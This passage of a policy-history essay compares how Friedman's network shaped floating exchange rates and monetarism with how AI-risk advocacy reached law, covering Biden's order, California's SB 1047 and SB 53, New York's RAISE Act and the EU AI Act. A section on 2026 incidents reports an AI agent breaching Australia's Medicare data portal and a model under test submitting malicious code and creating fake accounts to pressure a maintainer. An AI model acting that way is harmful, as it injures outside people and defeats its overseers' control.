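Truman writes that the officials at Camp David did not intend or expect to end the Bretton Woods system. They were finishing a programme to help Nixon win re-election, and they wanted other countries to raise the value of their currencies. In Truman's view, short-term capital flows destroyed the system because they could force a foreign central bank to buy billions of dollars a day. Bordo, in *The Imbalances of the Bretton Woods System 1965 to 1973*, calls American inflation the "elephant in the room". Neither explanation depends on the influence of the Mont Pelerin Society. In December 1971 ten governments agreed on a new set of fixed rates, with gold at $38 an ounce and wider margins, which suggests that they were not yet convinced currencies should float.

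The network's influence is much easier to see after June 1972, when Shultz replaced Connally at the Treasury. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, remarked that July that Shultz "thinks floating is the right policy". In September Shultz proposed a reformed system in which a country's gains or losses of reserves would signal that it should change its exchange rate. Kenneth Dam, who worked on the plan with him, later wrote that it had a "hidden agenda" of easing the world towards floating. In March 1973 the West German central bank had to buy a record $3.7 billion in one day, and European governments considered floating together against the dollar. Shultz and Herbert Stein, Nixon's chief economic adviser, interpreted the markets in a way that favoured allowing the joint float, while the Federal Reserve's economists were uncertain whether it would succeed. The currencies floated,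 and no American government has since restored a fixed rate. *The Decline and Fall of Bretton Woods* (Leeson 1999) describes Friedman's idea as passing from heresy to the academic majority view and then, through two Treasury Secretaries, into the monetary order.

Companies had their own reasons to support floating exchange rates. In the 1960s the American government protected the dollar by restricting what firms could invest abroad. Executives at first argued for exemptions within the Bretton Woods system. By 1969 some of them, including Arthur Watson of IBM, were calling for flexible rates, which would remove the case for controls. IBM earned 30 per cent of its income from foreign investment in 1965 and 49 per cent in 1974. National City Bank came out for floating two months after Camp David. Ki and Jeung conclude that economists gave these firms a diagnosis and a remedy, and that the firms'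 support then strengthened the supporters of floating inside the government. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's image of interests pushing a train while ideas, like railway switchmen, decide which track it takes.

Two comparisons support that reading. Canada floated its dollar in 1950, before Friedman published his essay, because foreign capital was pouring in, so a government could reach this policy without the network. In 1973 most European Community countries stopped pegging their currencies to the dollar but kept them tied to each other, and in 1979 they built a formal system for doing so. Their heavy trade with their neighbours explains part of the difference. Still, governments responded to the same inflow of dollars with different policies, and the man who made the choice in Washington already believed in floating.

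Shultz and Friedman got only part of what they wanted. The Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods* explains that both wanted floating exchange rates combined with restrained money growth. Nixon wanted a boom before the 1972 election and rejected the restraint, and inflation soared.

### Why stagflation discredited the forecasters

Leeson links the end of fixed exchange rates to the next policy on Friedman's list, control of the money supply. A central bank that must defend an exchange rate cannot also control its money supply. Once currencies floated, central banks could do so, and several countries began to set targets for money growth during a crisis that the standard economic models had trouble explaining.

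In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that over almost a century British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists took his curve to mean that a government could get a little less unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. In December 1967 Friedman told the American Economic Association that this trade-off was temporary. Edmund Phelps, an economist outside Friedman's circle, had independently worked out much the same argument.

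Suppose a government spends more to create jobs. Prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, so labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire. When workers notice, they demand higher pay. The extra jobs disappear and the inflation stays. The usual way to write this is:

inflation = expected inflation − a × (unemployment − natural rate)

The natural rate is the unemployment rate when inflation matches what people expected, and a is a positive number. Say the natural rate is 5 per cent and a equals 1. A government that holds unemployment at 4 per cent gets inflation one point higher than people expected. If people expect last year's inflation to continue, inflation rises from 1 per cent to 2, then to 3, and keeps rising for as long as the government holds unemployment there. Inflation falls only if unemployment stays above 5 per cent for a time, and during that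 time the country has both high inflation and high unemployment.

American consumer prices rose 11 per cent in 1974, and unemployment reached 9 per cent the following May. In Britain prices rose about 24 per cent in 1975 while more than a million people were out of work. Governments usually spent more to reduce unemployment and less to reduce inflation, so treating either problem made the other worse. They tried to hold down wages and prices by law instead. Nixon froze both for 90 days in 1971. Edward Heath's Conservative government in Britain fell in 1974 after the miners struck against its limits on pay.

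Friedman had made his prediction before the event, which gave him an authority that pamphlets could not have given him. But he had not predicted the fourfold rise in the price of oil in 1973–74, which raised prices and cut output at the same time. By the end of the decade Keynesian economists had added both supply shocks and expectations to their models. So the evidence had badly damaged the idea of a simple menu of choices between inflation and unemployment, but it had not proved that monetarism should replace it.

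### Monetarism in office

Monetarists start from the identity that the amount of money, multiplied by the number of times a year each unit changes hands, equals the price level multiplied by real output. If money changes hands at a steady pace, prices rise whenever the money supply grows faster than output. Friedman therefore wanted central banks to make the money supply grow at a low, constant rate and to stop trying to steer the economy from month to month. The assumption of a steady pace later failed, which affected the whole programme.

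A Labour government brought monetary targets to Britain in 1976, when sterling was falling and it needed a loan from the IMF. The prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party's conference that the country could no longer spend its way out of a recession, and the chancellor, Denis Healey, announced a target for the growth of money. Neither belonged to Hayek's network, and they were under heavy pressure from their lenders. The Thatcher government, whose ministers did believe the theory, went further in March 1980 with a four-year plan that lowered the target range for money growth from 7–11 per cent in the first year to 4–8 per cent in the last. Friedman nonetheless told a parliamentary committee that year that the government was trying to control money by the wrong methods.

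In 1975 the United States Congress asked the Federal Reserve to report targets for the growth of the money supply. The sharper change came in October 1979, when Volcker, whom Jimmy Carter had just appointed to run the bank, announced that it would concentrate on the quantity of bank reserves and let interest rates move freely. Rates approached 20 per cent. Few politicians would have voted for rates that high, and a money target meant the central bank did not have to defend them directly. Friedman complained that the new policy was monetarist only in rhetoric.

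West Germany's policies are hard to credit to the network. Its central bank was the first to announce a monetary target, in late 1974, and members of the society had served in its governments since the 1950s. Yet *Marketing Marketization* concedes that their influence there was limited in the early decades, and the country had no leader like Thatcher. Contrary to the usual account, Germann's thesis, *Pivotal Crisis* (2013), attributes the changes of the 1970s more to West German leaders' pragmatic efforts to cope with the crisis than to any American design.

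### Explanations that need the network less

The political scientist Peter Hall offered the best-known account of the British change in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993). He distinguished three degrees of change. A government may alter the setting of an instrument, such as an interest rate; it may adopt a new instrument; or it may change its goals along with its picture of how the economy works, which Hall called a policy paradigm. Healey's targets were a new instrument, while the Thatcher government changed the goals by putting inflation ahead of unemployment. Civil servants had handled the smaller changes, but after repeated failures the Treasury lost its authority, and the argument moved into the press, the financial markets and party politics until an election settled it.

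In Hall's account, people like Friedman had a role, because a failing paradigm needs a rival to replace it, but they deserve little credit for the outcome. Expert opinion in Britain did not change before policy did. In March 1981, with monetarists in power, 364 university economists signed a letter condemning the policy. Monetarism was also politically useful to Thatcher, because if money alone determined inflation, her government did not need to bargain with the unions over pay.

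Monica Prasad's *The Politics of Free Markets* (2006) compares the United States, Britain, France and West Germany, which suffered similar shocks, to explain why only some countries turned to neoliberal policies. The United States and Britain taxed income and property in ways that voters noticed, regulated business as an adversary, and aimed much of their welfare spending at the poor. Politicians there could therefore win middle-class votes by attacking taxes and welfare. France and West Germany relied more on taxes that people notice less, and their welfare systems also served the middle class, so the same attack appealed to fewer voters. Prasad's comparison is the closest this literature has to a controlled test, and it is strong evidence against the view that good organisation was enough. French liberals had hosted the Colloque Walter Lippmann, yet in 1981 French voters elected a government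 that nationalised the large banks. The institutional differences do not, however, explain the content of the programme that British and American politicians adopted.

Some historians give business the main role. Neil Rollings's *Cracks in the Post-War Keynesian Settlement?* (2013) finds that opposition to the postwar order was well established among British business organisations before Thatcher, and that they had links to the neoliberals. Employers disliked high taxes and state control without any prompting from economists. If business came first, the think tanks may have mostly made respectable what powerful businesses already wanted. Muehlhauser suspected this of the movement generally. But employers did not get everything they wanted. High interest rates and a strong pound hurt manufacturers so badly that in November 1980 the head of the Confederation of British Industry promised the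 Thatcher government a "bare-knuckle fight".

Daniel Stedman Jones stresses luck and political opportunity in *Masters of the Universe* (2012). He argues that Callaghan and Carter had already begun to change economic policy for practical reasons, and that these changes did not require the broader faith in markets that Thatcher and Reagan brought to it. The margins were thin. Callaghan could have called an election in the autumn of 1978, before a winter of strikes ruined his standing. His government fell in March 1979 by a single vote, 311 to 310. Healey, whom Stedman Jones thinks might have revived Labour, lost the party leadership in 1980 by ten votes. Thatcher's victory mattered much more for the laws against the unions and the sale of state industries than for monetary targets, which Britain would probably have had whoever governed, since Labour introduced them.

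The Nation's review of *The Great Persuasion* (2012), Angus Burgin's history of the society, describes a quarrel around 1960 so bitter that some of the founders resigned and the society almost collapsed. Friedman became its president in 1970 and came to think it should close, because its meetings had turned into pleasant "tourist attractions". By 1973 currencies were floating. The campaign for floating therefore owed less to the society as a body than to one faction of it, working with outsiders such as Triffin. The reviewer objects that Burgin overstates how isolated these men were, since parts of business and the political class backed them from the start, and the society's funding supports her objection.

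### Which decisions lead back to the network

Carter's deregulation of the airlines in 1978 fitted the ideas of the Chicago school, but the people who passed it came from elsewhere. Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, held the hearings that made high fares a public issue, with support from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Carter's regulator, the economist Alfred Kahn, was also a Democrat, and he began loosening the rules before Congress acted. They could point to cheap flights within California and Texas, where federal rules did not apply. Economists of many schools agreed with them, but most of the airlines did not. Alkire and Ritchie still cite deregulation under Carter as an early sign that free-market economics was gaining political force, and George Stigler, a founding member of the Mont Pelerin Society, had argued that regulators tend to serve the industries they regulate.

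Far fewer steps linked Friedman's advocacy to the end of the American military draft in 1973. He had recommended ending it in *Capitalism and Freedom*, and he sat on the presidential commission that unanimously endorsed an all-volunteer force in 1970. Nixon had promised such a force during his 1968 campaign, when many voters hated conscription because of the Vietnam War.

Vaughan's warning that successful movements rewrite their history applies to much of the testimony about such links. The IEA published Butler (2022), *Scaling the Heights*, a history of the Mont Pelerin Society whose subtitle advertises its "thought leadership". FEE, an American free-market foundation whose founder attended the first meeting, reported that the society had succeeded beyond what its members dared to hope when they numbered barely 200. Critics also have a motive to exaggerate. Econlib's contributor, himself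 a member, suspects that opponents credit the society with great power to make their own efforts look like brave resistance. He adds that its leading thinkers hardly ever held government office, which is true of Hayek and Friedman, but he leaves out allies such as Shultz. Triffin's remark about Machlup and the tapes of Connally are stronger evidence because they come from witnesses with nothing to gain.

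| Decision | Link to the network | Other pressures | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stops selling gold, 1971 | Sympathetic advisers, but Connally designed the package | Flight from the dollar, coming election | Weak |
| US accepts floating, 1973 | Shultz ran the Treasury and shared Friedman's view | Flight from the dollar, multinational firms and banks | Strong |
| US ends the draft, 1973 | Friedman wrote in favour and sat on the commission | Vietnam War, Nixon's promise | Strong |
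| Chile's market reforms, from 1975 | Economists trained at Chicago drafted and ran them | Military rule, very high inflation | Strong |
| British monetary target, 1976 | Friedman's theory, in the hands of unconverted ministers | Sterling crisis, IMF loan | Partial |
| US airline deregulation, 1978 | Stigler's research, among much else | Kennedy, Kahn, consumer groups | Mostly resemblance |
| Federal Reserve's new method, 1979 | Friedman's theory, used by a central banker who did not follow him | Inflation, weak dollar | Partial |
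| British four-year monetary plan, 1980 | Ministers who accepted the theory | Inflation, quarrel with the unions | Strong on aims, weak on methods |

Where the link is strong, somebody who already accepted the idea held the relevant post when events forced a choice. Chance played a large part in that. The historian Michelle Frasher, who worked in American and European archives, describes the monetary changes of the 1970s as the result of discord and trial and error, with crisis as the catalyst. Shultz had been at the Treasury for nine months when the last fixed rates gave way in March 1973. If the same crisis had come a year earlier, it would have fallen to his predecessor, Connally, who had just negotiated a return to fixed rates.

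## By what path have AI risk ideas reached policy so far?

Friedman wrote his memorandum on floating currencies 23 years before a crisis, with Shultz at the Treasury, created a chance to act on it. The idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe took about as long to get from its first organised advocates into an American executive order, or nine years counting from the book that made the idea respectable. A new president revoked the order less than fifteen months later. Since 2025 the idea has returned to law in a narrower form, mostly through requirements that AI companies disclose how they handle risk.

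### From the first books to Bletchley Park

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and far surpass human intelligence. In 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to create such a machine. He soon concluded that it would pursue whatever goals its makers gave it, that nobody knew how to give it safe ones, and that this problem had to be solved first. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller.

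In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a year-old charity, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI to a conference in Puerto Rico. Thousands signed the resulting open letter, which called for research into "robust and beneficial" AI and asked very little of governments. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles. California's legislature endorsed them in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

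So officials had heard the idea well before they acted on it. In October 2016 a committee of the Obama White House concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The British government wrote in its 2021 AI strategy that it took the long-term risk seriously, but it committed to little action on it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the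 most cited scientists in the field.

Governments then acted within months. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the same three company heads in May and announced an international summit in June. He chose Ian Hogarth to run a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models. Hogarth, an investor, had just warned in the Financial Times against a race to "God-like AI". On 1 and 2 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities.

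On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it required any company whose training run used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. No public model had clearly been trained with that many operations.

The field was only partly prepared for this opening. Testing was the idea closest to ready, because a few small groups had already begun checking models for dangerous abilities, and one of them had examined GPT-4 before its release. No draft law existed. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential outline of what such a law might contain. Biden's staff had to work with the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War.

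It is also hard to say how much of the policy activity in 2023 resulted from two decades of argument about AI risk. Millions of people had just used a chatbot that could write essays, and company heads were telling ministers that their own products might be dangerous. Much of Biden's order dealt with privacy, discrimination and jobs, which other campaigners had raised. The AI safety field probably contributed by having people whom officials could consult when they wanted to understand ChatGPT, and who had a worked-out account of catastrophe, a few tests and the names of others to call. This resembles the pattern Haas described, in which officials facing uncertainty turn to networks of experts.

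### How governments pulled back

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California, with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as a co-sponsor. The bill would have required companies to test large models to make sure they did not harm people, as Myrow reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* when it passed that August. Companies would also have had to hire outside auditors, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

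The bill applied to models that had cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics complained that a fixed threshold would soon catch routine systems and miss smaller models that reached the same abilities through more efficient training. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, reports in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that he found the bill too broad and objected that it did not regulate according to risk, but Newsom himself wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

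Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, tells federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI. That February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, the successor to Bletchley. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes international meetings as having turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

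The federal government also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Under the American constitution, Congress can override state law (pre-emption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were circulating similar language in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December Trump signed an order directing agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). An order cannot by itself cancel a state's law, so the White House has kept asking Congress to do so. The industry has spent money on elections in support of the same request (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want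 for their midterm millions*).

The British institute, which had staff, a budget and work that ministers with quite different worries could use, survived a change of government and a change of name. The next president could undo Biden's order with one signature, and did so on taking office. Floating currencies lasted because returning to fixed rates would have required many governments to agree on new rates and defend them, a protection that neither measure has.

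### California's second attempt

SB 53 is the law that grew out of the veto. Senator Scott Wiener introduced a smaller version in February 2025, and Tech Policy Press quotes him saying that he was "closely monitoring" a working group of experts. The group reported in June, and on 9 July *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the largest companies would have to disclose their safety practices. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener told a committee that Newsom's veto message had set up the group and that he had written parts of its report into the new bill.

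The experts summed up their advice as "trust but verify". Companies would design and publish their own precautions, and the state would have some means of checking them. Anthropic had already published a policy in September 2023 that set out which dangerous abilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them. AI safety researchers had promoted such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. By 2025 Wiener could ask companies to do what several had already volunteered to do. Anthropic made this point in its letter supporting SB 53, and contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before (quoted in California Legislature, 2025).

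SB 53 was at its strongest in July. It came out of a closed-door committee process weaker on 29 August, and by 5 September lawmakers had made dozens more changes. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology firms. When the newspaper asked who had requested which edit, his staff replied by email that they were "unable to answer these questions". Historians have Nixon's tapes for 1971, but there is no comparable public record of how SB 53 lost its audits.

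The legislature's analysis lists what lawmakers removed or weakened. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, although the working group had recommended outside checks. They cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They raised the annual revenue at which the heaviest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers, and a state department will send the legislature recommendations instead. Certain incidents became reportable only if they caused harm. One change made the law stricter by lowering the number of victims that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, after a committee chair asked Wiener where he had got the figure of 100.

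The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the biggest models, and SB 53 does not fix that. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which at the time meant Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two allied trade groups quoted that warning when they opposed SB 53. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the duty to hold back dangerous models and most of the legal exposure. Those provisions would have constrained companies, and their removal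 probably explains why SB 53 passed and SB 1047 failed better than the veto message does.

### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, developed the RAISE Act from a memo demanding that AI developers have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Andrew Gounardes carried the bill in the State Senate, and legislators passed it in June 2025.

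Two of the four demands, the audit and the whistleblower section, had already been dropped before the governor signed. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both removals among the changes made after signing, but MultiState dates them to earlier amendments and reports Bores's explanation that state labour law already covered most of the whistleblowing. MultiState tracks bills through their stages and has the sponsor's account, so its version is more credible.

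Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide whether to sign the bill. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators then pass agreed changes to it. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. In her signing memo, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the change to technology companies and other interested parties, who had pressed their views aggressively. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, and signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

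The amendments removed the bill's only outright prohibition, which had barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also dropped "distilled" models from the bill, which are small models trained to imitate a large one.

| Provision | California, before and after | New York, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030; removed September 2025 | Every year; removed before final passage, by MultiState's account |
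| Ban on releasing dangerous models | In SB 1047; never in SB 53 | In the text of June 2025; removed March 2026 |
| Largest fine | $10 million; now $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat offences; now $1 million and $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors; now employees only | Employees and contractors; now no special protection |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, with 24 hours added where lives are in danger |

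New York's law kept some provisions that California's lacks. Developers must register, name their owners and pay a fee that funds the regulator. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, without returning to the legislature. That power may eventually matter more than the lost fines. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Hochul raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" to turn a model off, which is close to what SB 1047 would have required in 2024.

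### Brussels took a different road

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover them. ChatGPT was released while the European Parliament was still working on its position, and made the gap obvious. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, but were mostly unsuccessful in the final negotiations in December.

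All providers of general-purpose models must now document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, the law presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that shows companies how to comply. Meta refused to sign it. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale. From 2 August 2026, the act lets the Commission fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

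European officials added the new problem to a bill that was already moving, an advantage the American campaigners lacked. As a result, the rules for catastrophic risk sit inside a much larger law about products, and critics of the whole law are also critics of those rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says general-purpose AI is more like a service and does not fit the product framework.

### Where the laws stand

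| Measure | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use; report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports, registration and a fee | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
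| Illinois frontier AI law | Similar duties, modelled on the other two | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, under one national standard | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

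The August update by the consultancy KPMG (2026) reports the law in Illinois, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

None of the American laws bars a company from building or releasing anything because it is dangerous. SB 53 does not set a standard for what a safety framework must contain, though a company that publishes one must follow it. Brookings describes this as a deliberate choice to require disclosure rather than limit what models can do. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project calls it "evidence-generating policy", meaning that the state collects information now to regulate better later. Critics think the state cannot learn much if companies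 may black out trade secrets and officials have no right to read the hidden parts. SB 1047 would have given officials that right.

Mandatory transparency has found support in unexpected places. The American Enterprise Institute, where Haberler and Friedman ran symposiums on exchange rates in the 1960s, published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which argues that transparency requirements are the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with thirteen authors, calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation. One of the thirteen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group and now works at Anthropic, so the praise is partly self-assessment and the call for stronger checks carries more weight.

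### The incidents of 2026

In September 2025, a Republican colleague asked Wiener whether SB 53 would stifle innovation. Wiener replied with a version of Friedman's argument about crises. He said that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, there would be a strong reaction that could really squelch innovation.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he thought its direct effects were minor (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026).

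The second incident happened in July at the AI Security Institute, which came out of Bletchley. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a live internet connection and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that no harm resulted, and that in a replay the model attacked just as often when testers told it that the target was a real and unrelated person.

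On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency repairs for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026). Here AI helped the defenders, and the fear was that attackers with the same tools would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the repairs. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers and none on a large scale.

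These events were only partly a crisis in Friedman's sense. They changed what people discussed but did not force governments to act. Ziosi describes once-hypothetical dangers as documented concerns, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but expected no quick result. In March 1973, by contrast, the West German central bank had to buy billions of dollars in a single day, and ministers had to decide before the markets reopened. After the Medicare breach, governments could express outrage and keep deliberating, and most have.

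The bills in Congress are only loosely connected to incidents. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Some of the most serious were proposed before the Medicare breach became public. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft of 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

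According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, the provision that both California and New York had dropped. It looks like an exchange in which companies would get one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, and safety advocates would get audits. Audits had also come back in California, where Newsom had signed legislation on them by mid-September, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

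In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far more drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced development. Canberra would not have learned of the breach any sooner under the act. The proposal fits Kingdon's description of advocates who already have a solution and look for a problem to attach it to.

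A duty to report incidents quickly was available and fits the Medicare case much better. California's SB 53 was in force in June, but amendments in September 2025 had limited some of its reporting categories to incidents that cause harm, so those categories probably don't cover an agent that enters a database and injures nobody. New York's 72-hour rule had not yet taken effect, and neither state's law requires companies to inform a foreign government.

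The international response was even weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although both countries had signed at Bletchley. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He was asking them to write a proposal, which suggests that no agreed text was ready.

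### Faster than the neoliberals, and with less to show

The Mont Pelerin Society first met 32 years before Thatcher took office. Biden's executive order on AI came 23 years after Yudkowsky's institute was founded, nine years after *Superintelligence* and eleven months after ChatGPT. Friedman, following Dicey, expected legislators to act on a philosophy they had absorbed when young, but nobody voting on SB 53 had grown up with the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hayek's slow conversion of teachers and editors cannot have contributed much in the eleven months after ChatGPT. Kingdon's model, in which a sudden problem brings together people who have already thought about it and politicians looking for something to do, fits better.

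The speed limited what governments adopted. When Shultz accepted floating, a clear majority of economists already wanted more flexible rates, and he had colleagues who could run the new system and defend it. In 2023 many scientists shared the AI safety field's diagnosis, but the field had hardly any agreed remedies, so governments adopted the easiest measures: a declaration, a testing body and a reporting rule that the next president could revoke. The field did better in 2025, because by then it had a failed bill to amend, companies that had already written safety frameworks, and a governor's report to cite. SB 53 became law less than twenty months after its predecessor was introduced.

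But even a proposal that is ready can be heavily cut before it becomes policy. Each time a text was close to being signed, it lost the parts that would have let outsiders check or stop the company. Something similar happened to the neoliberals when Nixon floated the dollar without the monetary restraint that Friedman and Shultz thought it needed. They still had their proposal ready when a second chance came in 1979 and 1980.

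Advocates of AI regulation have more prepared proposals now than they had in 2023, including audit requirements that legislators have already seen in several versions. But their gains may be less secure. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and the GW centre expects companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so three states may set the rule for the whole country. A pre-emption law could quickly end that. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act by 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

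## What did the think tanks do, and what are their counterparts in AI?

Think tanks wrote many of the policy proposals that organised neoliberals had ready for governments when an opportunity came. The IEA wrote for teachers and journalists and was prepared to wait decades for results, while the Heritage Foundation in Washington wrote for legislators who were about to vote. Organisations of both kinds now work on AI policy, and many of them also do technical research, which the free-market think tanks never needed to do.

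### How the IEA worked

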